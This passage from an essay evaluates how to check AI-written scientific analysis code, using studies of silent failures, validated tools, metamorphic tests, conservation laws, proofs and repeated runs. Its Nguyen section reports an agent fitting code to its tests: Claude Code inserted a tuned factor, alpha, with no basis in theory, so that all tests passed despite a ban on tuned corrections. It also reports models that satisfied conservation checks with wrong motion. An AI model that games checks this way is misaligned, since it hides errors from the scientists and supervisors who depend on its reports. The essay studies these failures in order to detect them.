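- **Silent failure:** the run finishes and the output looks plausible, but the numbers differ from the reference.
- **Obvious failure:** the run finishes, but an expert would reject the output at a glance.
- **Crash:** the program stops with an error or does not produce all the required files.

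Zhou and colleagues then gave every crashed run up to three rounds of self-debugging. In each round, the model received the error message and its own script or list of steps, then wrote a corrected version. The table shows the grades before and after.

| Grade | Free Python, first attempt | Free Python, after self-debugging | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
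| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

On the first attempt, 5% of the free-Python runs and 82% of the tool runs succeeded. Free Python produced 36 results that looked right, and 27 of them (75%) were wrong. The tools produced 145 such results, and 8 of them (about 6%) were wrong.

With the tools, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together succeeded in 83 of 84 first attempts, and self-debugging repaired the remaining one. The paper calls them the three strongest models, although its description of the experiment places Gemini 2.5 Flash in the middle tier. The two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, handled most of the shorter tasks but crashed on the two longest.

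All eight silent failures with tools came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Its usual mistake was to write `years: [1985, 1989]` when asked for 1985 to 1989, so the tool loaded two years instead of five. The list was valid and every tool worked correctly. A tool with separate inputs for the first and last year would probably have prevented this, but a scientist who wanted only 1985 and 1989 could then get all five years by mistake.

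### A water budget that was 1 to 2% off

One of GPT-5's free-Python scripts shows how hard a silent failure can be to spot. The task was to calculate a water balance, P − ET − Q, where P is precipitation, ET is evapotranspiration and Q is runoff, the water that drains from land into rivers. GPT-5 found the right variable for grid-cell area and drew a polished map with bar charts for the six basins. The basin averages were within 1 to 2% of the reference.

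GPT-5's script left out the land fraction, the share of each grid cell that is land. Coastal cells are partly sea, where the land model's values are close to zero. The average should cover only the land, but the script included the sea as well, which pulled the average down.

If a share s of the basin's grid-cell area is sea and the values there are zero, the script returns (1 − s) times the correct average. With a true runoff of 3 mm a day and 1.5% sea, it returns 2.955 mm. The obvious check on a water budget is whether the terms balance, but that doesn't help here, because all three terms shrink by the same factor:

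(1 − s)P − (1 − s)ET − (1 − s)Q = (1 − s)(P − ET − Q).

If the correct budget balances to zero, so does the wrong one.

A script by Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same task failed visibly. It could not handle the outlines of five of the six basins and gave all five the same default values, including 1.73 mm of precipitation a day. Any hydrologist would notice the error, because the Amazon basin gets more rain than the dry Orange River basin in southern Africa.

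### Why self-debugging raised the number of silent failures

Most crashes in free Python had ordinary causes. Many scripts failed because E3SM uses a calendar without leap years, and others had wrong file paths or imported the wrong library. One GPT-5 script tried to combine an array of length 360 with one of length 720. A half-degree global grid has 360 latitudes and 720 longitudes, so the script had probably confused the two axes, and it crashed only because their lengths differ.

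Zhou and colleagues attributed 24 of the 27 silent failures to units, averaging and weighting, or the choice of method. Some scripts converted the simulated water flows from millimetres per second to millimetres per day but left the observations in millimetres per second. A script by o4-mini multiplied by 86.4 instead of 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. Another, by Gemini, dropped all grid cells with negative runoff before averaging, which made the average too high.

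A self-debugging loop can act only on problems that raise an error. Suppose a script has a date error on line 20 and an unweighted average on line 80. Python stops at line 20 and reports the date error. The model fixes it, and the script runs to the end. The loop then stops because there is no further error message, and the average on line 80 stays unweighted.

A repair can also create a new mistake. For example, if a script crashes because a basin's outline is faulty, a model might replace the outline with a rectangle. The script then runs, but it averages over the wrong area. Zhou and colleagues think repairs often introduce errors of method or expose existing ones, but they did not count the two separately.

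The loop got 61 of the 111 crashed free-Python scripts to finish. Of these, 6 gave correct results, 16 failed visibly and 39 failed silently, which raised the total number of silent failures from 27 to 66. The success rate among repaired scripts was 10%, compared with 16% among the 57 scripts that had finished on the first attempt. A scientist would have had to tell the 6 new correct results apart from 39 new results that looked right but were wrong.

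With the tools, the loop got nine crashed runs to finish. Six succeeded and three were obvious failures. In those three, Claude Haiku 4.5 got the water balance to run by dropping the step that subtracts runoff, so it reported precipitation minus evapotranspiration (P − ET). Validated tools determine how each step is computed, but the model can still leave a step out.

The three strongest models accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that greater ability makes repaired code more convincing but not more correct. The counts are only weak evidence for this, because stronger models may repair more of their crashes. To judge whether their repaired code was less reliable, we would need to know what share of each model's repaired scripts were wrong.

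### The same mistakes in several models

Different models often made the same mistake, so comparing their answers would not reliably expose it. Several converted the model output but not the observations. In the river-flow task, five of the six averaged the daily flows over each month before looking for the extremes.

The monthly averaging can hide a flood. If a river carries 1,000 cubic metres a second for 29 days and 10,000 on the day of a flood, its highest daily flow is 10,000 but its monthly average is only 1,300. A scientist studying floods needs the daily figure. However, the task as summarised in the paper was to "compute summary statistics" of streamflow, with no mention of daily extremes, and the climate model's output was monthly, so monthly averaging might be defensible.

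During development, the catalogue listed several evapotranspiration data sets without the variable names used inside the files, and every model that Zhou and colleagues tested guessed the wrong name. They solved this by keeping one data set per variable and adding the variable's name in the file.

### How fair the comparison was

That correction also gave the tools an advantage, because the team improved the catalogue after seeing where models went wrong but did not try to find the best prompt for free Python. Zhou and colleagues accept that a different prompt would have changed the failure rates, and describe the free-Python runs as an illustration of the gap between the two methods. A sentence in the prompt about weighting by land area might have prevented GPT-5's error, but only a scientist who already knew about the problem would think to add it.

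A more serious issue is that, according to the code repository, PNNL's *ESFlow*, the reference runs used the same 24 tools as the runs they were meant to check. The paper calls its reference a handcrafted workflow whose output the team inspected, but the repository identifies it as Claude Opus 4.6's second run with the tools. If this applies to all seven tasks, seven of the 137 successes are runs compared with themselves. Leaving them out lowers the success rate only from 82% to 81%.

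A more important problem is that the reference results and the tool runs rely on the same tools. An error in a tool would appear in both, so the tool runs would count as successes and a free-Python script that did the calculation correctly would count as a failure. An anonymous referee raised this problem in September 2026, in the open peer review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, and asked what independent checks the team had made on the tools and the reference results.

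The referee also questioned the grading. The paper defines success as a match with the reference down to the last bit. Two correct programs can easily fail that test, because computers round after every operation:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

Runs that use the same tools on the same inputs round in the same way, but a newly written script may round differently. According to PNNL, the automatic check allows a difference of 1%, but it covers only the tool runs, and people graded the free-Python output by hand. These graders may have ignored tiny rounding differences, but the two methods did not go through the same test.

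Some differences may also have been defensible choices. One listed cause of failure is that GPT-5 calculated grid cell areas from the geometry of a sphere instead of reading them from the climate model's file. Another is that scripts used bilinear interpolation, which estimates values between grid points, where the reference used a method that preserves the total amount of water. The reference method is better for a water budget, but bilinear interpolation is common and may be adequate for a map.

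These doubts affect the count of silent failures more than the overall result. Even if every silent failure in free Python were really a success, only 36 of the 168 first attempts (21%) would have succeeded. After self-debugging, 81 (48%) would have succeeded, compared with 85% for the tools.

The referee also asked whether the free-Python scripts could call the validated tools, and PNNL said they could not. The experiment therefore compared models that had 5,000 lines of expert code with models that had none. It shows that the expert code helps, but not that forbidding all other code does. Testing that would require a third group of models that write free Python and can import the same tools.

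The models are also old, and they had to write each script without opening the data files or running any code. Current agents routinely do both, so they would avoid many of the crashes caused by calendars and file paths, and the 5% success rate is a poor guide to how they would perform. It is less clear how many of the errors of method they would avoid, since none of those produced an error message.

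### A repeat test with newer models

Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller comparison in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, with newer models that could execute their own code. The task was to analyse photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser excites it. The brightness I depends on the laser power P roughly as I = aPᵇ, and the physicist wants to know b. A validated tool and three commercial models each analysed the same data four times, with the same plain-language prompt.

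| | Exponent b over four runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Validated tool | 1.025 every time | 34 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 4 min 21 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 5 min 15 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 0.24, from invalid fits | 1 min 50 s |

Gemini missed a unit conversion in all four runs and fitted the wrong part of the spectrum. GPT-5.5 used a different procedure each time. It found one peak of light in the first run and two in the others, and it changed how it subtracted the background. Claude's exponents were all close to the right value, within the uncertainty of 0.027 that Adamidis and colleagues give for the fit, even though Claude had fitted the wrong peak in most runs.

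The comparison used one data set and four runs per model. The prompt didn't specify a fitting method, so some of the variation reflects reasonable choices. Repeatability also doesn't show that the tool is correct, because a faulty tool returns the same wrong number every time. The tool's exponent was within 0.02 of the one the researcher had worked out by hand, which is better evidence.

### The cost of building a tool

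To build the tool, Adamidis and colleagues asked a doctoral student 30 questions about how she analysed her spectra. Seven of her answers, which she had never written down, contradicted the tool's first version. For example, they had fitted a single curve to the relation between power and brightness, but she used two, with a break at about 10 microwatts. They had also measured the area under each peak, while she used its height.

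The interviews dealt with the unstated conventions that worry supporters of the intent view. The student had to explain her method only once, and every later analysis followed it. Programming the tool took about an hour, and most of the effort went into checking and correcting it on real data. A simpler tool for electron microscope images took about a day in all. An analysis that had taken her two weeks now takes minutes.

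Fixed tools are less worthwhile if the scientist hasn't settled on a method. Adamidis and colleagues say that such tools offer little for exploratory work, and exploring data is a large part of what scientists use AI models for.

Sometimes the catalogue has no tool for the question. ESFlow covers rivers and land, so it can't compute an index of El Niño, which requires sea temperatures. The safe response is to decline, but Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will build a workflow from the available tools anyway. Every step then works correctly, but the result answers a different question. ESFlow's lists of steps also can't include conditions, such as using a second data set if the first has gaps.

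### When the tool is wrong

A scientist who relies on a validated tool no longer reads the code behind each result, so a mistake in the tool can spread further than a mistake in one script. Chang's lab had used its inherited program in much the same way for five years.

A tool that experts have checked can also become wrong later. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tool may keep running and silently return incorrect results if a new version of the climate model changes its variable names or output conventions. Suppose the model used to report runoff per square metre of land and now reports it per square metre of the whole grid cell. The tool would still find the variable and apply its land weights, but coastal values would be too low. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the tools to a version of the climate model and rerunning tests with known results, which requires continuing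 work.

Tools that translate between programs need care. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) describes tools for fluid simulations that let a model request "skin friction" without knowing that one program stores it as `Cf` and another as `wallShearStress`. This prevents scripts from failing silently when a scientist switches programs. But `Cf` is normally a coefficient without units, while wall shear stress is a force per area, so a tool has to convert the values as well as find the right name.

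Many tools that scientists offer to AI agents have had no such care. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological databases and similar resources on ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific tools, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The test cases targeted suspected weaknesses, so the result isn't an estimate of how often the tools fail in normal use.

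Most of the faults arose before the agent received the data. The databases' own programming interfaces caused 52, and the small functions that connect those interfaces to the agent caused another 25. For example, ClinVar, a database of genetic variants and disease, marks which laboratory reports contribute to its overall classification of a variant, but the connecting function drops that mark, so an agent can't tell which reports were used. Other tools returned only part of the available records, and the agents often failed to mention that the results might be incomplete.

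Agents also misread correct output. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, gives each binding site a score of −10 log₁₀(Q), where Q measures how likely the site is to be a false positive. A score of 50 means Q is 0.00001. One agent treated the score as a general measure of confidence and did not apply the formula.

So the restriction is only as good as the checks on the tools. Zhou and colleagues argue that these checks are manageable because each tool does one small job, and that a few tests on inputs with known answers are usually enough. For instance, a test of the basin-averaging tool could include a coastal basin with uniform runoff on land and none over the sea. The correct average is the runoff on land, and a tool that ignored the land fraction would return a lower number.

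## The view that results should be checked against known quantities

Tests on inputs with known answers, which Zhou and colleagues recommend for validated tools, work equally well on a script a model has just written. Supporters of the fourth view would therefore let a model write any code and check the results. Scientists may not know the answer for their real data, but they usually know something about it, such as how it must change when the data change or what it should be in a simple case.

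### Shuffling the stations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output must change, if at all, when the tester changes the input. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed testing programs this way in 1998, as an answer to the oracle problem. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), so a tester can check a sine function against this rule without knowing the sine of any particular angle. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that one relation can serve as the test oracle for millions of automatically generated inputs.

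Suppose a scientist wants each day's mean temperature from the square table of stations and days, but the model's function averages over the wrong axis.

```python
def daily_mean(t):
    return t.mean(axis=1)        # wrong: should be axis=0

daily_mean(temps)                # [12, 22, 32]
daily_mean(temps[[2, 0, 1]])     # [32, 12, 22]   stations in the order C, A, B
```

The order of the stations in the table does not affect how warm a day was, so both calls should return the same numbers. The correct function returns [20, 22, 24] both times. The faulty function computes one number per station, so its results change order when the stations do. The scientist can see this without knowing any of the correct means.

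The same shuffle also catches a function that uses the right axis but skips the first row. `t[1:].mean(axis=0)` returns [25, 27, 29] for the original order and [15, 17, 19] for the new one. But a function that takes the median instead of the mean would pass, as would one that returns the temperatures in the wrong unit.

Some relations can't detect a given mistake. Adding 6 degrees to every reading raises each mean by 6, whichever axis the function averages over. Adding 6 degrees only to the second day's readings works better, because one of the correct function's outputs then rises by 6, while all three of the faulty function's outputs rise by 2.

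For other calculations, the output has to change. In the earlier example of area weights, the equatorial cell was at 300 K and the cell at 60 degrees was at 270 K. Exchanging the two temperatures should lower the global mean from 290 K to 280 K, because the larger cell is now colder. Code without area weights returns 285 K both times.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how many errors such relations catch in programs that look for the cheapest or most profitable plan within given limits. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, and meeting zero demand should cost nothing. Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs and caught 56.1% of the core errors they planted. An earlier method, which flags programs whose results move by less than 5% when one input goes to an extreme, flagged 54.9%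 of the correct programs.

Li and Hai also proved that some errors go undetected. If code reads the price of a van trip in cents instead of dollars, the total still rises when the price rises, so changing that price doesn't reveal the error. Swapping all the van and truck numbers can expose it, because the total should stay the same. Five van trips at $10 and two truck trips at $30 cost $110, and so do two van trips at $30 and five truck trips at $10. Code that divides the van price by 100 returns $60.50 for the first plan and $50.60 for the second.

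The perfect record on correct programs depended on knowing whether each number in the request was a cost, a limit or something else. In trials closer to ordinary use, a language model extracted these roles from the text and sometimes got them wrong. Li and Hai examined the alarms on programs whose final value was correct and traced only 23.2% to real defects. A further check removed most of the false alarms caused by misread text.

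### Invented data with known answers

A scientist can also run the code on a small invented table whose correct result is easy to work out. Giving each axis a different length, such as three stations and five days, exposes many wrong-axis and broadcasting mistakes that a square table hides. A length of 1 is a poor choice because broadcasting can stretch it to match another array's length.

The shape doesn't help if the output is a single number or has the same shape as the input. The values themselves can then carry the information:

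```python
station, day = np.indices((3, 5))
codes = 10 * station + day       # station number in the tens, day number in the units
# [[ 0,  1,  2,  3,  4],
#  [10, 11, 12, 13, 14],
#  [20, 21, 22, 23, 24]]

codes.mean(axis=0)               # [10, 11, 12, 13, 14]
codes.mean(axis=1)               # [2, 12, 22]
```

In the first result, the units digit increases with each day and the tens digit stays at 1, the number of the middle station, so the code has averaged over the stations. In the second result, the tens digit increases with each station and the units digit stays at 2, the middle day, so the code has averaged over the days. This check also works on a square table. If the code skips the first station, the daily means run from 15 to 19 instead of 10 to 14. After a step that rearranges the table, a scientist can tell from any value's digits which station and day it came from. Axes with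 more than ten entries need more digits, for instance `1000 * station + day`.

These tests take only a few lines, which matters because many scientists write none. But an invented table contains no broken gauges or duplicated rows unless someone adds them. It also has to match the layout of the real file. If the invented table has stations as rows and the real file has days as rows, the function will pass the test but average over the wrong axis on the real file.

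### Limiting cases and conservation laws

Physical theory also provides known quantities. In a limiting case, an input takes an extreme or simple value for which the answer is clear. If both ends of a metal rod stay at 100 degrees, the whole rod must settle at 100 degrees. In the faulty wormhole code, space should have been nearly flat far from the black holes. Under a conservation law, a particular total cannot change. If no heat enters or leaves the rod, its total heat must be the same at the end as at the start.

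*When LLMs Solve ODEs* (Rushdi) tests how much such laws reveal. Six frontier models produced numerical solutions of differential equations, which describe how a system changes over time. Rushdi then computed two signals that don't require the true solution. The conservation residual R measures how far a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, drifts. Step consistency S measures whether the solution obeys the equation from one step to the next.

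A weight on a spring shows why both are useful. In suitable units, its position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and its energy (x² + v²)/2 stays constant. Suppose the weight starts at rest at x = 1. The table compares the true motion with three wrong ones.

| Proposed motion | Energy | Does it obey the equations? |
|---|---|---|
| x = cos t, v = −sin t (correct) | 1/2 throughout | Yes |
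| x = cos 1.1t, v = −sin 1.1t | 1/2 throughout | No. The position changes 10% faster than the velocity allows. |
| x = 1, v = 0 | 1/2 throughout | No. The spring pulls, but the weight never moves. |
| x = 2 cos t, v = −2 sin t | 2 throughout | Yes, but it starts at x = 2. |

The energy doesn't drift in any row, so R is zero for all four. The second row follows the right path at the wrong pace, which Rushdi calls phase drift. After about 31 units of time, it puts the weight at x = −1 when the true position is x = 1. Rushdi found that R detected catastrophic failures but missed phase drift, and that a solution could satisfy the conservation law trivially, as the motionless weight does. S detects both problems. Neither signal detects the error in the last row, but comparing the starting positions does.

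Within each model's solutions, S ranked the errors well. Spearman correlations for the six models were between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. A scientist can therefore use S to decide which solutions to inspect first, but not to determine how large the errors are from the ranking. One good score is also little guide to the next attempt, because some models' errors varied more than 1,000-fold across identical prompts. Rushdi judged the solutions themselves, so the same signals could be computed for a program's output.

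A conservation law can also miss an error of scale, such as the missing land fraction in GPT-5's water budget.

### Tests that experts write before the code

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, have a human expert turn physical laws into tests before a model writes any code. Their example was the ignition delay of hydrogen, the time a hot mixture of fuel and air takes to ignite, in a container of fixed volume. Typical tests for such a calculation include:

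- The mass fractions of all the substances add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1.
- Pressure, density and temperature obey the ideal gas law.
- The share of nitrogen, which is inert here, does not change.
- The temperature stays within physical limits, and the pressure and density are positive.

One AI agent writes candidate programs, and another runs the tests and reports any failures. Unlike ordinary self-debugging, this loop also reacts to a program that runs but breaks a physical law. The system produced a passing program in four of five trials and ran out of budget in the fifth. The resulting program's output differed from that of an expert's program by 0.003% on average.

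Five commercial models and agents from 2025 failed at the same task. They did not receive the tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the tests contributed.

The tests listed above would miss some of the other models' mistakes. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used assumptions or formulas for constant pressure, although the container had a constant volume. A gas at constant pressure also conserves mass and obeys the ideal gas law, so those tests would pass. Checking that the gas's total internal energy stays constant would catch this mistake. Llama 3.3 defined ignition as the moment when the temperature had risen by 100 degrees. Its program ran, and checking conservation laws could not reveal the mistake, because it lay in the definition of ignition.

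Sharma and Raman write that when generated code fails despite the tests, the expert's tests are at fault. This puts a heavy burden on the expert, who also has to choose sensible tolerances. Sharma and Raman's first test, as printed, allows the sum of the mass fractions to differ from 1 by only 10⁻¹⁶. Fractions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would fail it, because Python computes their sum as 0.9999999999999999.

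### Comparison with trusted code

A scientist who has a trusted program for the same quantity can compare the numbers directly. *LQCDMaster* did this for 70 quark calculations that experts had also programmed by hand. All 70 of the agent's scripts ran, and 63 matched the expert results to within about 10⁻¹². Three had the opposite overall sign, and four, all for baryons, were wrong in other ways. Only the numerical comparison revealed these seven differences. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of GPT-5.4, 56 scripts matched, three had the wrong overall sign or phase, and 11 failed, some only because of the layout of their output.

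A reversed sign is harmless when it cancels, as it does when physicists find a particle's mass from the ratio of two successive values in such a calculation, but it remains in other quantities. *LQCDMaster* classes these cases as mismatched conventions, so even a comparison with expert code requires agreement on what the number means.

Each calculation took the experts one to eight hours and the agent about four to eleven minutes. Much of the time saved is lost if somebody has to write a reference program for every new quantity. When the physicists used the agent for a calculation that, to their knowledge, nobody had done before, they still compared its result with that of an independently written program. The results agreed within the statistical uncertainty.

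Trying new code on a problem that someone has already solved takes less effort. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, made this a rule while working with Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Claude produced the ideas, proofs and code, and Padhi ran the computations and insisted on checks. Padhi lists the errors they made and reports that comparison with an independently known quantity exposed every one, while "none was detected by inspection".

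Several were silent errors in code. One program used a wrong limit on the degree of a polynomial, which corrupted a sequence of numbers from about the 104th term onwards. Checks on the early terms missed the error, which showed up only when Padhi fitted a formula to the whole sequence. Another program truncated fractions to whole numbers, so it reported that a correct formula didn't fit the data. Such an error is easy to overlook because it looks like a real negative result. A sign error spoiled two days of output before the discrepancy turned out to be exactly twice a known term.

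Padhi does not count agreement between two parts of the same construction as validation. In one case, each of five steps had passed a check against the step before it. A twenty-line script then compared the end result with seven values from outside the construction, and all seven agreed. An agent in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, skipped this kind of comparison and checked its results with the same model that had produced them.

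A check can also pass for the wrong reason, so Padhi ran versions that should fail. One formula had two layers, and a version without the second layer disagreed with the known counts in exactly the cases where that layer mattered. A scientist can do the same with the shuffle test by deliberately changing `axis=0` to `axis=1` and confirming that the test fails.

Padhi's record is good evidence for such comparisons but weaker evidence against reading code, because Padhi's mathematical training was one university course in multivariable calculus and an expert reader might have spotted some of the errors. The list also can't include errors that no comparison exposed. Combinatorics suits the method unusually well, because many of its answers are whole numbers that a computer can confirm by brute force in small cases.

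### Checks depend on intent

The shuffle test would reject correct code if the scientist wanted station means. Supporters of the intent view can therefore object that a check is also a statement of intent, and may be wrong or incomplete like any other.

The objection is correct, and some ambiguities remain after every obvious check, such as the two definitions of a daily mean discussed earlier. Shuffling the readings changes neither result, and adding one degree to every reading raises both by one degree. To write a test that distinguishes them, the scientist has to know which convention the station uses.

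But people can often name a property of the answer even when they can't specify the whole calculation. A scientist who never thinks about axes will still agree that the order of the stations shouldn't affect a day's temperature. Other properties hold under any sensible reading of a request. For example, proportions within a cell should add up to 1, so a total of 1.82 is a mistake.

### A correction that passed every test

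A more serious difficulty is that a model can fit its code to the checks. When Rushdi told models to keep the conserved quantities constant, some produced solutions that did so but moved incorrectly. Systems that test and revise their own work may have the same problem. For example, the agent in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) runs physical tests on its simulation scripts and rewrites them until they pass or it reaches its limit on rounds.

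In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), Nguyen, a physicist, describes supervising Anthropic's agent Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The reference values came from CLASS-PT, an established program. The agent fixed 10 of the 15 recorded problems without help, mostly by tracing a numerical difference back to its source.

Near the end, two of the nine outputs were still off by 1 to 2%. The agent inserted an adjustable factor, α, into one of the formulas, tried values from 0 to 1 and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference. Every test then passed, but α doesn't correspond to anything in the theory or appear in CLASS-PT. The agent had tuned it to one set of cosmological parameters, the numbers that describe the universe's contents and expansion. According to Nguyen, the formula would give wrong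 predictions for any other set.

The area-weights example shows how this happens. Code without the weights returned 285 K when the right answer was 290 K. Multiplying its output by 290/285 makes that test pass. If the colder cell then cools from 270 K to 240 K, the right answer becomes 280 K, but the patched code returns about 274.7 K.

Nguyen exposed the patch by setting α to 0. Errors elsewhere in the output rose above 1%, a sign that α was compensating for a deeper fault. When Nguyen asked what α stood for, the agent confirmed that α had no basis in the theory or the reference program. The formula had treated the blurring of a pattern in the galaxies as equal in all directions, although the galaxies' motions make it stronger along the line of sight. Three lines of code corrected this, with no adjustable factor, about 50 minutes after the patch went in.

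The project's rules already banned tuned corrections and called for tests with varied parameters. But the agent had treated α as an ordinary parameter, and the varied tests did not reveal that it was a tuned correction. Nguyen recommends automating the step that revealed this, by setting each tuned number to an extreme value and rerunning the tests.

Comparison with the reference also did not lead the agent to fix its design, and extra tests would not have solved this. For 33 sessions, the comparison showed errors of 8% to 86% in six of the outputs, while the agent adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. The agent kept that design even when Nguyen suggested, in general terms, that it might be wrong, and changed course only after Nguyen explained the missing physics. This evidence comes from one project with one supervisor, and Nguyen classified the interventions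 partly from memory.

### What a formal proof adds

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs that somebody runs, a formal proof can cover every input of a given kind. A model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense.

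Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the EconoTimes report *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is that for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

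Averaging an ordinary table over either axis causes none of those events, so a proof that the code cannot crash would succeed for both. To exclude the wrong axis, the proof has to concern the result. For every table with m stations and every day j, the property would be

result[j] = (1/m) Σᵢ temps[i, j],

where i runs over the stations. Code with `axis=1` does not satisfy this. But if the person who writes the property mixes up stations and days, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services.

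Claude has also proved a property of this more demanding kind. The OpenNET report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. Few scientific analyses have such a standard, but a scientist could still ask for a proof of a metamorphic relation, for instance that reordering the stations in a table never changes the daily means.

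Proofs in exact arithmetic can miss rounding errors. The variance formula in GPT-5.5's faulty kernel is algebraically correct, so such a proof would not reveal the error.

The translation from ordinary language can also go wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, does not correspond to the written proof. The checker had only the Lean version, so it could not detect the difference.

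## Whether repeated runs and model reviewers expose the errors

Checking code against a known quantity requires a person to supply that quantity. Two other methods take little effort and don't require anyone to know the right answer. A lab could have a model write the same program several times and compare the results, or it could have another model read the code.

### Disagreement between runs

Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task, used to take about as much work as the first. A model can now write ten in a few minutes. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the disagreements between such programs reveal about their errors.

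Suppose a model writes many programs for the same request. Let E be the probability that one of them, picked at random, gives the wrong output for a randomly chosen input. Let D be the probability that two of them, picked independently, give different outputs for the same input. Measuring E requires knowing the right outputs, but measuring D only requires running the programs.

Two correct outputs are always equal. If the outputs differ, then, the first program or the second must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and each program is wrong with probability E. Therefore

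D ≤ E + E = 2E, so E ≥ D/2.

If pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, at least 15% of the model's outputs are wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested whether comparing repeated runs exposes errors, using 16 models from 2025 and earlier and 590 short Python exercises from the MBPP and HumanEval collections. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise, and the researchers compared them on 1,000 automatically generated inputs. The exercises came with correct solutions, so the researchers could also count the errors that the comparison missed. When a model made an error on an exercise, its programs disagreed at least once in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval.

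They also varied the number of programs for one of the models, GPT-4o. The table shows what share of the exercises with errors had at least one disagreement.

| Programs per exercise | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Using fifty programs instead of ten raised the cost for MBPP from $9 to $44. Using 10,000 test inputs instead of 100 helped only a little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the share on MBPP from 54% to 81%.

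Agreement between runs was weaker evidence. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% over all exercises and 19% on those that showed no disagreement. On HumanEval, the rates were 11% and 5%. Some of these errors may come from the exercises, because Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions can be wrong.

They also point out that the method never raises a false alarm, since the outputs of a model that makes no errors would never differ. This holds only if every input has exactly one correct output. A request for a daily mean temperature has two defensible answers, and two correct simulations that use random numbers will rarely match exactly. When the outputs of scientific programs differ, at least one program may be wrong, but the programs may also be answering slightly different questions or using different random numbers.

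A disagreement between programs also doesn't show which one is wrong. Even a mismatch with the official answer doesn't always mean the program is wrong, and on SciCode it often didn't. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports the same problem in six physics benchmarks. Experts reviewed answers that had been marked wrong and found that most were not the model's fault.

### Why shared mistakes escape

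Suppose a scientist wants the mean temperature at each station from the square table of stations and days, and three runs all write `temps.mean(axis=0)`. Each program returns [20, 22, 24], which are the daily means. All three outputs are wrong, so E is 1. But the outputs are identical, so D is 0 and the bound is only that E is at least 0.

Suppose two programs are each wrong on some input with probability e, independently of each other. If all wrong programs make the same mistake, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If no two wrong programs return the same number, the two agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − (1 − e)².

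| Chance that a program is wrong | Disagreement if all make the same mistake | Disagreement if all mistakes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If every wrong run makes the same mistake, repeated runs disagree just as often when the model is wrong 90% of the time as when it is wrong 10% of the time. A scientist who sees almost no disagreement therefore can't tell whether the task was easy or the model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

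Majority voting also misses mistakes that most runs share. Suppose a model fails on 10% of its attempts, averaged over many tasks. If every task has a 10% chance of failure and runs fail independently, at least two of three runs will be wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But if the model always fails on one task in ten and never on the others, the vote is wrong on 10% of tasks, no better than a single run. Errors are correlated when several runs or models tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. On a task where 90% of runs make the same mistake, a vote of three runs returns the wrong answer 97% of the time.

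Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either, since several of those in the ESFlow experiment made the same unit mistake.

### The same 184 missing eyes
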